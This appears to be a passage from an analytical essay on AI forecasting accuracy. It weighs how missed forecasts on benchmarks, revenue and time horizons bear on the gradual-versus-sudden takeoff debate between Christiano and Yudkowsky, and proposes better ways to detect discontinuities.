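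The most recent scores are for forecasts that Cotra made in January 2026. She chose five kinds of task, such as playing video games, organising events and doing mathematics. For each, she named one task that she gave AI about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one that she gave about a 20% chance. In August, with help from two AI models, she judged on Planned Obsolescence that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had expected. Progress in mathematics was well ahead of her forecasts. Making films and organising events were roughly on schedule, and no AI was close to planning a wedding for 100 guests.

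Her probabilities implied that AI would manage about five of the ten tasks by December. By mid-August it had clearly managed two and probably a third. It had also managed a fourth in spirit by proving new theorems, though it might not have been able to write the paper well enough for a top journal. That count is close to what her forecasts implied, so the evidence for a faster pace is mainly how early the successes came. She also warned that tasks that are easy to specify tend to be easier for AI.

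### From a missed forecast to a jump

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists unpredictability among the things that make AI more dangerous, because abilities often appear sooner than experts expect and safety measures lag behind. A low forecast is evidence for a jump only if AI moved well off a trend that someone could have drawn beforehand, and did so in a single step. Experts can also be surprised when AI stays on its trend, because they ignored the trend, started from an old figure or were too confident. In other cases, the trend may have sped up.

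Cybench is the clearest case of forecasters neglecting a trend. After reading their explanations, Epoch AI suggests that many relied on a feeling that the test was hard instead of extrapolating earlier scores. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because they might make a model look dangerous. Neither mistake is evidence for or against a smooth rise in cybersecurity skills.

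Revenue is a better candidate for a break in trend. Many forecasters assumed that it would double or triple in a year, and it grew about 4.8-fold. But part of their error came from the starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used an OpenAI number from August 2024. By the end of that year, the companies were earning about $6.4 billion a year. If forecasters multiplied the starting figure by an expected growth rate, correcting that figure would have raised the median forecast from $16 billion to about $22 billion and removed roughly half the error on a logarithmic scale.

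The remaining surprise is modest when measured in years. Tripling from $6.4 billion would have brought revenue to $19.2 billion, and at that rate it would have taken about five more months to reach the actual $30.4 billion. If the old trend was only a doubling each year, revenue ended the year about 15 months ahead of it. A lead of five to 15 months fits a trend break and is far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, although two year-end figures can't show whether revenue grew steadily or in bursts.

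This miss may even favour the gradualists. Christiano expects AI to generate a lot of revenue before it becomes decisive, while Yudkowsky expected institutions to block most of the economic effects of moderately capable systems, so revenue growing faster than optimists predicted is somewhat more likely on Christiano's view. The evidence is weak because $30 billion is a tiny part of the world economy, and Yudkowsky could accept that much revenue without changing his argument.

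The trend in time horizons that Cotra forecast also seems to have sped up. By early March she thought her forecast was clearly too conservative, and METR's measurements show horizons growing faster than before. If milestones have been arriving 30 to 50% faster than she expected, AI would have been only two to three and a half months ahead of her schedule after seven months.

The Olympiad result fits neither group well, since there was hardly any trend for forecasters to ignore or for AI to break. Forecasters gave low probabilities to the scores AI reached on MATH and MMLU, but that doesn't show whether extrapolating from earlier scores would have been more accurate. The institute's finding about trend lines covers all 38 questions together, so it doesn't show how trend lines did on the AI benchmarks alone.

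Comparing a yearly forecast with the year's result doesn't show whether progress was gradual or sudden. The survey's median forecast for FrontierMath was within a percentage point of the result, but 22 of the 38.7 points gained from the original starting score came at once, when o3 raised the record from 2% to 24%. The organisers updated the starting figures several weeks after the survey opened, so some respondents knew about o3 and others apparently reasoned from the older numbers. FrontierMath is also a narrow test with a short history, and gradualists expect jumps on narrow tests.

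How much a missed forecast should change the prior for a decisive jump depends on how often such misses would happen anyway. Suppose forecasters underestimate AI progress in 80% of cases when a jump is coming and in 70% when none is. Another low forecast would then raise a 5% prior to only 5.7%. Now suppose a single new system would land far above a published trend line for a broad measure 25% of the time when a jump was coming and 5% of the time otherwise. Seeing that happen would raise the same prior to about 21%. Nearly all the misses on record are low forecasts like those in the first example.

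Repeated underestimates also give forecasters an indirect reason to raise their probability of a jump. Christiano said that losing the Olympiad bet would be evidence that his error bars were too narrow in general. A forecaster whose 8% events happen more than 8% of the time should also be less confident in a 5% estimate for a jump. If they think there is a 30% chance that their low probabilities are unreliable, and that the right figure for a jump would then be 15%, their overall estimate rises to 8%. They should also give more weight to an unexpected slowdown for the same reason, so this is more a reason to plan for a wider range of outcomes than to expect a jump in particular.

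### Why few scores separate the two views

In reply to Jotto999's essay, Christiano said he would have liked to bet with Yudkowsky on more central topics, and that he expected the Olympiad result to be "mostly noise". But both men expected most trends to continue in the short run, so a forecast that continued a trend would not have given either of them an advantage over the other.

Yudkowsky had given examples of events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as programmers of ordinary talent earning $10 million a year, or the world economy doubling within four years before the end of the world. Christiano didn't expect many such programmers. He was willing to bet on the economy, but noticed that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end. If Yudkowsky won just before the end, the result would come too late to be a useful warning to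 anyone else.

Other forecasts can be scored early, but they provide little evidence about which group forecasts better unless the unlikely event happens. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. On a logarithmic score, the experts would beat the superforecasters by 3.2 bits if he does and lose to them by 0.12 bits if he doesn't. A decade without such events could therefore leave the two groups with almost equal scores.

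Several correct forecasts can also provide little more evidence than one if they depend on the same thing. In the table of tournament results, the experts did better than the superforecasters on all four AI questions, but all four depended on how quickly language models improved. Multiplying the four ratios, as if the questions were independent, gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, or six bits. Treating the questions as one and averaging the bits gives odds of less than 3 to 1, or 1.5 bits.

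Correlated questions provide less evidence than independent ones. As a rough formula, *n* questions with an average correlation of ρ contain about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent questions. Five benchmarks with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent questions, and 1,000 would be equivalent to only 1.25. Epoch AI notes that scores on the AI Digest survey's benchmarks are quite strongly correlated, perhaps because they all reflect the same general ability. Getting all five right may therefore be little more evidence of forecasting skill than getting one right.

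Forecasters' short-run accuracy has also had little relation to their long-run opinions. Among the AI Digest respondents, those who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations near zero between people's accuracy on its 38 questions and their estimates of the risks humanity faces by 2100. So we can't tell who is right about superintelligence from who best predicted benchmarks.

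Part of the problem is that organisers usually ask forecasters to predict the best score on a certain date, and a high score could result from a jump, a trend break or steady growth that people underestimated. Sarma and colleagues say that the field still has too few forecasts with known outcomes to check anyone's calibration, and they recommend monitoring that can detect discontinuities as well as extend trends. Forecasters could start by predicting the largest lead that any single new system will have over the previous record on a broad index, measured in months of progress at a rate fixed beforehand. A gradualist would put most of the probability on a few months and very little on several years. People who expect a jump would have to say how much more probability they put on several years, and whether they expect such a lead before the decisive system arrives.
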